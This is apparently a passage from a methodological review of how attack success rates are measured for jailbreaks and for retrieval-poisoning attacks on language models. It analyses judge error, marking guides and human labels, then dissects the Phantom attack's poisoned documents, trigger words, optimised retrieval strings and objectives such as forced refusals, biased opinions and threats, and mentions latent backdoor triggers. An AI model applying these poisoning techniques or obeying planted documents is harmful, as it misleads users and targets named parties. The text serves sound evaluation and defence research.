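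### Requests that a model is allowed to answer

The 160 requests for which plain repetition reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat come from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. The team wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any attack, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

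Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless. One in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One would clearly break the policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

Most of the trouble comes from the wording. Eight of the ten requests begin with "Can you" or "Could you" and say little about the campaign. One of these eight was for help with producing social media posts, and Llama 3's reply requested more information and contained no posts. A judge could count that as compliance, although the user received no campaign material. Llama 3 refused the only request that was clearly a violation, which was about how to target undecided voters with AI-written messages.

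Chu and colleagues reported that the political activities category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. Since only one of the ten requests clearly breaks the policy, that rate is weak evidence of how readily those models break it. The 83% success rate for plain repetition has the same weakness, because some of those successes may be answers that no company would object to.

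Harmless requests also make attacks look more alike than they are. If a model always answers a share h of the list, and an attack succeeds on a share a of the rest, the measured rate is

h + (1 − h) × a

With h = 0.4, an attack that works on 20% of the truly harmful requests scores 52%, and one that works on 60% scores 76%. The second attack is three times as successful as the first, but its measured rate is only about one and a half times as high.

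Testers can first send every request without an attack and drop those the model answers, but this ties the list to particular models. If a tester keeps only the requests that model A refuses, A's no-attack rate is zero by construction, while model B may answer some of them and look less safe than it would on a neutral list. Refusals also depend on settings such as temperature. Bin Safi kept only requests that the models refused at temperature 0, and at 0.7 the refusal rate for plain requests changed by two points on one model and five on another. Policy changes can also mean that a request no longer belongs on the list. Souly and colleagues mention, for example, that OpenAI lifted a ban on military uses.

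### What an answer has to contain

The simplest rule counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. A program can apply it by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and Huang and colleagues found that this keyword search was the most common judging method in their survey. But an answer can avoid refusing without being any help. One team reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and included an excerpt that seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack, the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

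"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer harmful requests. To separate the two effects, it applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions, where refusal wasn't an issue. Counting every non-refusal as a success therefore tends to overrate the jailbreaks that damage the answers most.

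StrongREJECT's judge, a language model with written instructions, allows for this by giving partial credit:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that isn't a refusal and is rated 0.5 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.625. GuidedBench also gives partial credit, based on the share of points in the marking guide that an answer covers.

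An average of partial scores isn't the share of requests that succeeded, even when a paper calls it an attack success rate. An average of 30% could mean that the model fully answered 30% of the requests, or that it answered all of them but covered only 30% of the points each time. Huang and colleagues contrast the roughly 30% that the best jailbreak reached on GuidedBench with success rates above 90% in earlier work. Some of that drop comes from stricter judging and some from using different requests and averaging partial scores, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

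Even a fairly detailed rule leaves some cases undecided, such as when a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it. Bin Safi first let such answers count as refusals, then classified them as evasions. This raised the share of non-refusals, as judged by Claude Opus 5, by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two later decisions about the labels, it raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the answers were the same. The share of answers that complied with the request hardly changed, going from 21.8% to 22.0%. A paper should therefore say whether it reports the non-refusal rate or the compliance rate, and preferably give both.

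### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can misapply even a clear rule. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful.

Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per request. A share α of the answers is harmful, and the judge catches TPR × α of them. The remaining 1 − α is harmless, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − α). So the rate a tester should expect to measure is

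expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. Suppose the true success rate on both is 50%. On system A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46, or 46%. On system B, it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so the expected measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, or 60%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers correctly on both systems, but it makes B look 14 percentage points more vulnerable.

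Chao and colleagues measured both error rates for six judges, using 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples. Three experts labelled the jailbreak answers and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a true success rate of 30%.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | TPR | FPR | Expected rate if the true rate is 30% |
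|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 56.0% | 90.9% | 64.2% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 10.0% | 34% |
| HarmBench's judge model | 78.3% | 87.3% | 26.8% | 45% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 13.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 94.5% | 11.6% | 36% |

HarmBench's judge and Llama Guard differ by only six points in agreement, but their expected attack success rates are 45% and 18%. HarmBench's judge mostly errs by flagging harmless answers, and Llama Guard by missing harmful ones, so a reader can't tell from agreement alone whether a published rate is too high or too low.

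Automatic judges can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate each of 1,361 answers, which came from 17 jailbreaks and four models. They then ranked the jailbreaks by success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, once from the human ratings and once from each automatic judge, and correlated each judge's ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. StrongREJECT's two judges reached 0.85 and 0.90, and HarmBench's reached 0.82. Keyword search had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people had rated them less successful.

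The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a tester knows the judge's TPR and FPR, solving the formula for α gives an estimate of the true rate:

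α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 50%, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50%, which removes the false difference between them.

The correction only works with error rates that apply to the answers being scored. Applying A's error rates to B's measured 60% would give (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 73%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%. A tester therefore can't simply copy the TPR and FPR from the paper that introduced the judge, because those rates come from answers produced by other models and attacks.

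The formula also becomes unreliable when a judge is little better than chance. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so a three-point error in the measured rate becomes a 30-point error in the estimate. If the measured rate is lower than the FPR, the estimate is negative, which means at least one of the inputs is wrong or chance has had a large effect.

Finally, the formula applies to single attempts. In a best-of-K test, a failed request counts as a success if the judge wrongly flags even one of its K answers. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a request that gets 100 harmless answers has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of counting as a success. A judge that is accurate enough for measuring a one-shot rate may therefore be useless for measuring a best-of-100 rate.

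### Judges react to style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's error rates change when only the style of an answer changes. They took 100 of the answers that Chao and colleagues had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harmful content almost unchanged.

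Three of the four judges missed harmful stories more often than harmful originals. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 instead wrongly flagged more of the harmless stories, 18% compared with 12% of the harmless originals. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

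HarmBench's increase of 24 points amounts to only 12 of the 50 harmful answers, but an effect of that size matters. Half of the answers were harmful, so its judge would report a success rate of 55% on the originals and 39% on the stories. A jailbreak that presents requests as fiction tends to get answers that read like fiction, so this judge would probably underestimate its success rate compared with that of a jailbreak that gets plain lists of steps.

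Bin Safi found a similar problem with real jailbreak answers. Eight language models each labelled the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0%, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, to 24.8%, with gpt-oss-20b. The judges were proportionally much closer on the share of answers that weren't refusals, which ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%.

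The lowest compliance rates came from three small judge models that labelled most of the harmful answers "evasion". The instructions defined evasion as retreating into fiction, general education or disclaimers without harmful detail, but these judges seem to have applied the label to fiction even when it contained harmful detail. The main comparison judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 26 answers to requests presented as fiction as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of those 26 as compliant. Without the three small models, compliance ranged only from 12.2% to 24.8%.

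High overall agreement can hide this failure. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance in 900 answers from another target, Gemma 3 12B, while Claude Opus 5 found 179 compliant answers. Yet Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78.0% of the answers. A judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have reached almost 72% agreement, because most of the answers were refusals.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge used each label. A reader who sees 180 evasions and no compliance would then know to check the evasions by hand. Bin Safi didn't test models trained specifically for safety judging or instructions without an "evasion" label, so the results don't show that all small judges fail. Size alone also doesn't explain the differences between judges, because gpt-oss-20b labeled slightly more answers as compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b did.

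### How often a flagged answer is really harmful

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A version of StrongREJECT's judge screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

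The researchers then gave four other judges a selection of the flagged answers, half of which were harmful. On average, these judges were right less than 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Chao and colleagues found agreement of about 90% for the best judges, but their set of answers included harmless examples that no attack had touched. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge had already flagged all the answers, so most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify, were gone. The near-chance accuracy on these answers therefore doesn't show that judges do as badly on everything a model writes.

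False positives are still a serious problem for attack success rates, because the numerator consists entirely of flagged answers. The problem is worst for attacks that produce many answers, since each answer is another chance for a false positive. Of the attacks shown in one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues checked their own Best-of-N rates by hand, so those rates should be less affected.

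*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. For system A above, the precision is 0.38 ÷ 0.46, or 83%, so the corrected rate is 38%, although the true rate is 50%. The researchers labelled only flagged answers, so they couldn't estimate how many harmful ones the screening judge had missed.

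Multiplying by precision can also understate a best-of-K success rate. Suppose a request has five flagged answers, each with a 22% chance of being truly harmful. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is harmful is 1 − 0.78^5, or 71%, so counting the request as 22% of a success is too low. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake on all five, which would lower that chance. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

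Adding more judges has limited benefit, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong according to the human labels. When an attack uses a judge's score to guide its search, as one of the five did, it may find answers that score higher without being more harmful. Using a different judge for the final count reduces that risk, but doesn't remove it if both judges share the same weakness.

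### Giving the judge a marking guide

Many judges have to decide for themselves what a harmful answer to each request would contain. Huang and colleagues instead wrote a guide for each request, with 4.3 points to check on average. A typical point is whether the answer names at least one specific tool for the task or describes a particular step. The judge only has to mark each point yes or no.

They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro score the same answers and measured how much the scores varied between the three models. According to their summary, the guides reduced this variance by at least 76%, which is the reduction relative to one component of StrongREJECT's score. The reduction was 73% relative to another StrongREJECT component, and 82% to 83% relative to the complete judging methods of StrongREJECT, HarmBench and PAIR.

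Part of this reduction may occur only because the guide allows partial scores. If two models call an answer a success and a third calls it a failure, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.22. If the three disagree about a single point in a five-point guide, which is also one disagreement, the scores might be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.009. A fairer test would compare how often the models disagree on individual yes-or-no decisions, or convert the guide's scores into successes and failures before computing the variance.

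The guides also seem to reduce false positives. Among answers that misunderstood the request, the judge with guides flagged 7%, compared with 22% for HarmBench's judge and 39% for StrongREJECT's. These percentages are approximate because a language model picked out the answers, and a few answers in the test contained some harmful information.

With a marking guide, an answer that reaches the harmful goal by a route the guide doesn't cover can score zero. All three models would then give the same wrong score, with low variance between them. Six safety experts reviewed the guides to make this less likely. Some judges also refuse to score certain answers. GPT-4o declined 2.4% of the answers because of their content, and Huang and colleagues gave those answers top scores. They dropped GPT-4o-mini as a judge because it declined 5.5%.

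### What human labels can settle

People can't read every answer in a large study, but they can read a sample and estimate the judge's errors on the models and attacks that the study compares. The sample has to include answers that the judge labeled harmless. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find 80 harmful, then read 100 of the other 700 and find 5 harmful. The estimated number of harmful answers is 300 × 0.80 + 700 × 0.05 = 275, so the success rate is about 27.5%. This method doesn't need a TPR or FPR from another paper. A tester who compares two attacks should take a separate sample for each, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

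Bin Safi used a weighted sample of this kind. People judged 99 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and found a compliance rate of 27.1% after weighting, compared with 16.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same answers. This suggests that Gemini was too strict and that the judges with higher rates were closer to the human ratings. The sample is too small to show which of those judges was best.

People agree much less often on how to label borderline answers. The two experts who labelled 700 answers for Huang and colleagues agreed on 93% of them. Bin Safi's annotators, who had six labels to choose from, agreed on 85% of a shared sample from one model and 79% from another. For the Qwen answers that Gemini had labelled evasive, people chose the same label less than half the time. When the success rates of two attacks differ by three percentage points and people disagree about 10% of the answers, the attacks'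 ranking may depend on who did the labelling.

Human annotators also apply whatever definition they are given. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and broken code is nearly useless by that standard. Two groups of annotators, each following one of these definitions perfectly, could report very different success rates for the same answers. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the difference, because it comes from the definitions.

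Most annotators can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Bin Safi didn't test whether the compliant answers were usable, and volunteers from outside the project labelled them. An ordinary reader can judge whether an answer about chemistry or malware is detailed and on topic, but checking whether it is correct takes a specialist and sometimes an experiment.

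## Choosing the objective and trigger of a poisoned document

An attacker who plants a document in a retrieval system has to choose what the document should make the model do (the objective) and which word in a user's question should bring it up (the trigger). Jailbreak tests don't involve these choices. Anyone who measures such an attack also has to pick objectives and triggers, and most testers try only a few.

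Both choices affect a chain of two events: the retriever picks the document, and the model then follows it. Let r be the share of test questions for which the retriever picks the document. Let g be the share of those questions on which the model produces the outcome the attacker wants, and b the share of the remaining questions on which that outcome occurs anyway. Then

success rate = r × g + (1 − r) × b

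If the outcome never occurs by itself, b is zero and the rate is r × g. A document that the retriever picks for 90% of the questions and the model then follows 80% of the time has a success rate of 72%. So does a document that the retriever picks for 72% of the questions and the model always follows. A developer who sees only the success rate can't tell whether to work on the retriever or on the model.

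Attackers can also trade one factor for the other. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), which attacks systems that search images of document pages, optimises a single picture for both steps at once, and the attacker chooses how much weight each step gets.

### The Phantom experiments

Phantom, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, is a good case for studying the two factors because its main results tables list retrieval failures next to success rates. It plants a single document with up to three parts: a string of tokens that gets the document retrieved, an optional string that weakens the model's resistance, and an instruction in plain English.

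To make the first string, they copied a set of unrelated questions and added the trigger to each copy. A search program then looked for tokens that made the document's embedding similar to those of the copies and dissimilar to those of the originals. The test questions instead came from the roughly one million real user questions in MS MARCO and already contained the trigger. Each rate is based on 75 answers, from 25 questions and three runs. The main experiments used names of brands and celebrities as triggers, three for each objective.

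The reported rates probably count all 75 answers, including those where retrieval failed. The main table's caption describes the rates as applying when the document is retrieved, which would exclude those answers. But the paper's definition of attack success refers to a percentage of the user's questions, and the figures fit that better. For "amazon", the retriever missed the document on 9.3% of the questions, so the rate of biased opinions can't exceed 90.7% if every question counts. The four models' rates were between 80.0% and 89.3%. No biased-opinion rate in the table exceeds the corresponding limit, and Llama3-8B's 96.0% for "lebron james" equals it. An appendix also restates the results as numbers of successes out of 25.

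On this reading, the 93.3% for "iphone" on Gemma-2B already includes the retrieval failures. Multiplying it by 0.907 to get 85% would subtract them twice. The formula can instead be solved for g, using the no-attack refusal rate of 52.0% as b:

g = (0.933 − 0.093 × 0.52) ÷ 0.907 = 0.98

Gemma-2B refused about 98% of the time when the document was in its context. This estimate assumes that questions for which retrieval failed were as likely to end in a refusal as the others.

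### How the objective changes the rate

Chaudhari and colleagues tested 24 combinations of trigger and model for refusal and biased opinions, and 22 had success rates between 80% and 100%. Attacks with more harmful objectives succeeded much less often.

| Objective | Triggers | Target models | Retrieval failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to answer | iphone, netflix, spotify | Four open models | 0.0–9.3% | 66.7–100.0% |
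| Biased opinion | amazon, lebron james, xbox | Four open models | 4.0–10.7% | 80.0–96.0% |
| Unrequested email | Marilyn Monroe | Llama3-8B | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Insult to the user | BMW | Vicuna-7B | 2.7% | 52.0% |
| Death threat to the user | BMW | Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 28.0% |

The retriever almost always picked the document about BMW, so nearly all the failures to produce insults and threats occurred in the second step. The models never produced either with the plain instruction alone. The optimised string raised the rates to 52.0% for insults and 28.0% for threats. The plain instruction was enough to cause refusals on all four models. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to retrieval systems tending to decline when unsure of an answer.

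They also found that insults were easier to obtain than threats, which fits what developers train models to avoid. But the insults came from Vicuna-7B and the threats from Llama3-8B, so some of the 24-point gap may come from differences between the models.

Refusal and biased opinion have a similar problem in the main experiments, because each has its own three triggers. The paper's results for two other question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, allow a better comparison. There, Vicuna-7B faced both objectives with the same triggers:

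| Trigger | Refusal | Biased opinion |
|---|---|---|
| nfl | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| olympics | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| basketball | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| disney | 94.7% | 78.6% |

Refusal succeeded more often than biased opinion for every trigger, by 3 to 33 percentage points. Some of these refusals would have occurred without an attack, but the paper doesn't report the refusal rate for these questions when there is no attack. The objective also affected retrieval, because the encoder reads the whole document and a different instruction changes the embedding. For "basketball", the retriever failed to return the poisoned document for 3.5% of the questions when the document called for refusals and 10.7% when it called for biased opinions.

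Even under one objective, a success can mean different things. The instruction for biased opinions required the model to open with a fixed statement of hatred for the brand or person. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B tended to follow this statement with invented complaints, while Gemma-7B more often declined to answer after making it. Llama3-8B tended to make the statement and then answer the question properly, in one case with a correct-sounding account of Amazon Prime. All of these responses seem to count as successes. If they do, the 88.0% success rate for "amazon" on Llama3-8B reflects much milder damage than a similar rate on Vicuna-7B.

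For leaks of the retrieved documents, the paper reports how closely the output matched the documents, for instance by the length of the longest passage copied word for word, but gives no success rate. Turning such a measure into a rate requires a cut-off, and a lower cut-off gives a higher rate.

### Subtracting what happens without an attack

The no-attack rate matters most for refusals. The last column of the table below estimates the share of otherwise answered questions that the attack blocked. The estimate is the increase in the refusal rate divided by the share of questions answered without the attack (100% minus the no-attack rate). It assumes that the attack never turned a refusal into an answer.

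| Target, trigger "iphone" | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack | Increase | Share of answerable questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52.0% | 93.3% | 41 points | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3% | 88.0% | 75 points | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3% | 80.0% | 31 points | 61% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.7% | 74.6% | 68 points | 73% |

Gemma-2B is the most vulnerable model by success rate, and Llama3-8B is the least. By increase, Vicuna-7B is the most vulnerable and Llama3-8B the second most. The increase measures how many more refusals users would see. The last column better measures how strongly a model resists, because an attack can't block a question that the system would have refused anyway.

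The weakest result is "spotify" on Gemma-7B, with 66.7% refusals under attack and 57.3% without it, a difference of seven answers out of 75. The 66.7% alone would make the attack look fairly successful.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to make two closed models refuse to answer. Success rates were 50.7% to 68.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.7% to 25.3% on GPT-4, which the paper calls non-trivial. The paper doesn't report how often these models refused without the attack. The four open models refused 6.7% to 57.3% of the time without it, so the attack may have had little or no effect on GPT-4.

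If the tester adds a trigger to the questions, the control has to include the trigger but not the document, because the trigger alone may make a question so odd that the system declines to answer. If the tester keeps only the questions that the system still answers in this control, the no-attack rate becomes zero and the success rate estimates the value in the last column of the table. One paper could then report 93% and another 86% for the same attack on Gemma-2B.

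A model can give the attacker's false answer even without an attack. Dahal and Xiong found that Llama-3-8B gave the false answer to 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions with the poisoned passage present, but it had already done so for 17 without the passage. The total rose by 43, but comparing the results question by question shows 46 new cases, so the false answer must have disappeared from three of the original 17. When they removed the poisoned passage and ran the model again, 45 of the 46 new cases went away, which is fairly strong evidence that the passage caused them.

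The larger Llama-3.1-70B gave the false answer to 8 questions without the passage and 57 with it. It has the lower success rate of the two models but the larger increase, 49 points against 43. Results also vary with the question set. On Mistral-7B, the no-attack rate was 19% for HotpotQA and 5% for Natural Questions, and one poisoned passage raised these to 80% and 72%. The success rate is 8 points higher on HotpotQA, although the increase is 6 points larger on Natural Questions.

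### How the trigger changes each factor

Refusal rates on Llama3-8B were 74.6% for "iphone", 81.3% for "spotify" and 93.3% for "netflix". Solving for g again gives the refusal rate when the document is in the model's context, which is about 82% for "iphone", 81% for "spotify" and 96% for "netflix". The gap between "iphone" and "spotify" therefore comes almost entirely from retrieval, while the higher rate for "netflix" means the model itself responded differently.

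With the optimised string, the second factor depends even more on the trigger. On Vicuna-7B, the string raised the rate of biased opinions by 20 points for "xbox" and by 64 points for "lebron james". In the table below, "own string" means a string that Chaudhari and colleagues developed on the target model. "Other model's string" means one they developed on Vicuna-7B for use on Gemma-7B, or the reverse.

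| Target | Trigger | Plain instruction | Own string | Other model's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | amazon | 57.3% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | lebron james | 17.3% | 81.3% | 22.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | xbox | 68.0% | 88.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-7B | amazon | 41.3% | 82.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-7B | lebron james | 50.7% | 82.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemma-7B | xbox | 40.0% | 84.0% | 29.3% |

Without a string, "lebron james" was the hardest trigger on Vicuna-7B and the easiest on Gemma-7B, so no single ranking of triggers holds for both models.

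The last column shows the success rate for an attacker who can't inspect the target model. Chaudhari and colleagues cite the non-zero rates as evidence that the attack transfers between models, but a document with no string does better in four of the six cases. Transferring the "amazon" string from Vicuna-7B to Gemma-7B would have made the attacker's success rate 13 points lower than leaving it out. The document as a whole does transfer, since a different model often follows it, but these results give little reason to think the optimised string does.

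The first factor depends on the trigger and the retriever together. These are the shares of questions for which three retrievers missed the document:

| Retriever | xbox | netflix | lebron james |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 10.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Contriever-MSMARCO | 48.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| DPR | 36.7% | 29.3% | 62.0% |

When the attackers optimised a separate document for each retriever, "Lebron james" was by far the best trigger on Contriever-MSMARCO, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and by far the worst on DPR. With DPR, the rate of biased opinions for that name can't exceed 38%, even if the model always complies. When the attackers instead reused a document optimised for Contriever, Contriever-MSMARCO ranked it among the top five texts for 16% of questions, and DPR never did.

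The similarity measure can also determine whether the retriever picks the document. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two embedding vectors. Suppose a question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), an honest passage has (0.5, 0.8) and a poisoned one has (3, 0). The poisoned passage scores higher than the honest one by dot product (1.8 against 0.94) but lower by cosine similarity (0.6 against 0.996). An attack that optimises the dot product can gain from making its embedding longer, but cosine similarity cancels that gain.

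Whether a trigger word works also depends on how much the document is optimised. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests, a document that merely repeated the trigger word never reached the top five. For "xbox", an optimised string of 32 tokens failed on 82.3% of questions, one of 128 tokens on 4%, and one of 256 tokens on none. A claim that a word "works as a trigger" is therefore incomplete without the retriever, the similarity score and the length of the string.

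Changing k can have opposite effects on how often the poisoned document is retrieved and how often the model follows it. When k rose from 5 to 10 on Gemma-2B, retrieval failures for "xbox" fell from 10.7% to 6.7%, but the success rate also fell, from 88.0% to 70.7%. When the document was retrieved, the model followed it about 99% of the time with k = 5 but only 76% with k = 10. The figure was also only 79% with k = 3, so the extra honest texts don't readily explain the drop. The paper describes the attack as robust to k, but this is a fair description for only one of its three triggers, "amazon", whose success rate barely changed.

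Some of the variation is chance. For "amazon" on Gemma-2B, the three runs averaged 20 successes out of 25, with a standard deviation of 5, so a single run could plausibly have given 60% or 100%. Using more questions per trigger changed little. For "iphone" on Vicuna-7B, the rate was 88.0% with 25 questions and 92.8% with 75. More questions make the estimate for "iphone" more precise but provide no information about other names.

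### Which words can serve as triggers

An appendix to the Phantom paper takes up the wider question of which words can work at all. For a trigger to be viable, some embedding v must exist that scores high enough to be retrieved for every question with the trigger and too low for every question without it. In symbols, let f(q) be the embedding of question q, and s(q) the score of the last text that makes the top k. A viable trigger needs a v with

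f(q) · v > s(q) for questions with the trigger, and f(q) · v < s(q) for all others

If s(q) were the same for every question, this would mean that a flat boundary separates the embeddings of the two groups. If each embedding had only two numbers, the boundary would be a straight line with all the "xbox" questions on one side and all the others on the other. A tester can check for such a boundary without having a corpus or running the attack.

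Chaudhari and colleagues took 198 words from the vocabulary of the MS MARCO questions and, for each word, 50 questions that contained it and 50 that didn't. A flat boundary separated the two groups' embeddings almost perfectly for nearly every word, so the existence of a boundary couldn't predict which words would work as triggers. They instead used the distance between the groups' average embeddings as the predictor, then ran the retrieval half of the attack on all 198 words. The distance predicted success reasonably well, especially when it was very large or very small.

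For measurement, the more important result is that the attack succeeded at most once for about half of the 198 trigger words. The appendix defines a trigger as viable if the attack succeeded more than once, a threshold chosen because it splits the words roughly in half.

The triggers in the paper's other experiments did far better. Twelve have published failure rates on Contriever, all 16.7% or lower. If half of all words are viable, the chance that 12 words drawn at random would all be viable is 1 in 4,096. The 12 are clearly not a random sample, and the paper doesn't present them as one. It uses common brand and celebrity names because they appear in real questions and an attack on them would damage someone's reputation. Such names may also be easier triggers, since questions about Netflix differ in subject from most other questions, unlike questions containing "often". The appendix gives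 no optimisation budget for the 198 words, so a longer search might have made more of them viable.

Later researchers have mostly tried new kinds of trigger. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) lists attacks triggered by the meaning of a question or by a controversial topic. Each study uses few triggers, probably because of the computation required. *Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks as scaling poorly because each target phrase needs its own computationally intensive optimisation. Its attack reuses one part of the document across targets, which should reduce the computation needed to test dozens of triggers.

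### Frequency, ambiguity and length

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines a trigger-based attack in a way that assumes the trigger tokens occur often in connection with the attacker's topic. This frequency determines how many people an attack reaches. A trigger that appears in one question in 10,000 and succeeds 90% of the time affects 9 questions in 100,000, while one that appears in one question in 100 and succeeds 30% of the time affects 300.

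The test method also favours frequent words. A collection of a million questions contains 25 natural questions with a given word only if the word appears in at least one question out of 40,000. The tests in the appendix needed 50 questions per word, which raises the requirement to one in 20,000. The name of a small company or a private person would rarely appear that often, so these results leave out many targets that a personal enemy or a local competitor would choose. A tester can write questions about such a name, but then the questions are no longer a sample of what users ask.

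If the trigger word is ambiguous, the test questions containing it may be about different subjects. "Amazon" can mean the shop or the river, and "credit", which Chaudhari and colleagues used in a demonstration on Nvidia's ChatRTX, can refer to loans, films or university courses. Suppose the attacker cares only about the shop, and the retriever picks the poisoned document for 19 of 20 questions about the shop but only two of five about the river. The overall failure rate is 16%, but the rate for questions about the shop is 5%. If the trigger is a topic, someone has to decide which questions belong to it, and a tester who includes borderline cases will probably measure more failures.

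Ambiguity also raises the opposite risk, that the retriever picks the document when it shouldn't. The retrieval failure rate covers only questions with the trigger, so a document that the retriever picked for every question would have a failure rate of 0%, even though users would soon notice it. A tester should therefore also measure how often the retriever picks the document for questions without the trigger, including related questions, such as ones about PlayStation when the trigger is "xbox". Triggers that a model learns in training have the same problem. Three emoji gave similar success rates in *RAGLeak* (2026), but *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) used medical phrases as triggers and found the planted behaviour in 28% to 29% of cases without the phrase.

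Phantom's triggers are one or two words long, which is too narrow a range to show whether trigger length matters. The length of the question may matter more. An embedding summarises the whole question, so one word probably shifts it less in a long question than in a short one. MS MARCO's questions come from a search engine and tend to be brief, so success rates on them may be higher than they would be against a chatbot whose users write whole paragraphs.

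### Choosing triggers before seeing the results

A team that tries many triggers and publishes only the ones that worked will report a success rate that is too high for triggers in general. If half of the triggers fail completely and the rest average 85%, the average over all of them is about 43%. Readers can't correct for this unless the team reports how many triggers it tried.

Whether this selection is an error depends on the attacker. Someone who doesn't mind which large company they embarrass can test 50 names in private and use the best one, so the best rate among 50 triggers describes that threat fairly well. But a competitor of Netflix can target only that name. For a company that wants to know its own risk, the relevant figure is the average over a random sample of similar names, including every retrieval failure.

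The sample of test questions raises the same issue. The UniC-RAG attack uses a small set of documents to influence the answers to many different questions. Tran and colleagues say its success depends on how closely the attacker's sample resembles the questions users eventually ask.

A tester who can test only ten triggers could draw them at random from a list of company names, fix the list before the first run and publish all ten results. The distance measure from the Phantom appendix requires only the questions and the encoder, so the tester could compute it for every name on the list and check whether the ten are typical or easier than most.

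## Choosing the corpus that receives the poisoned documents

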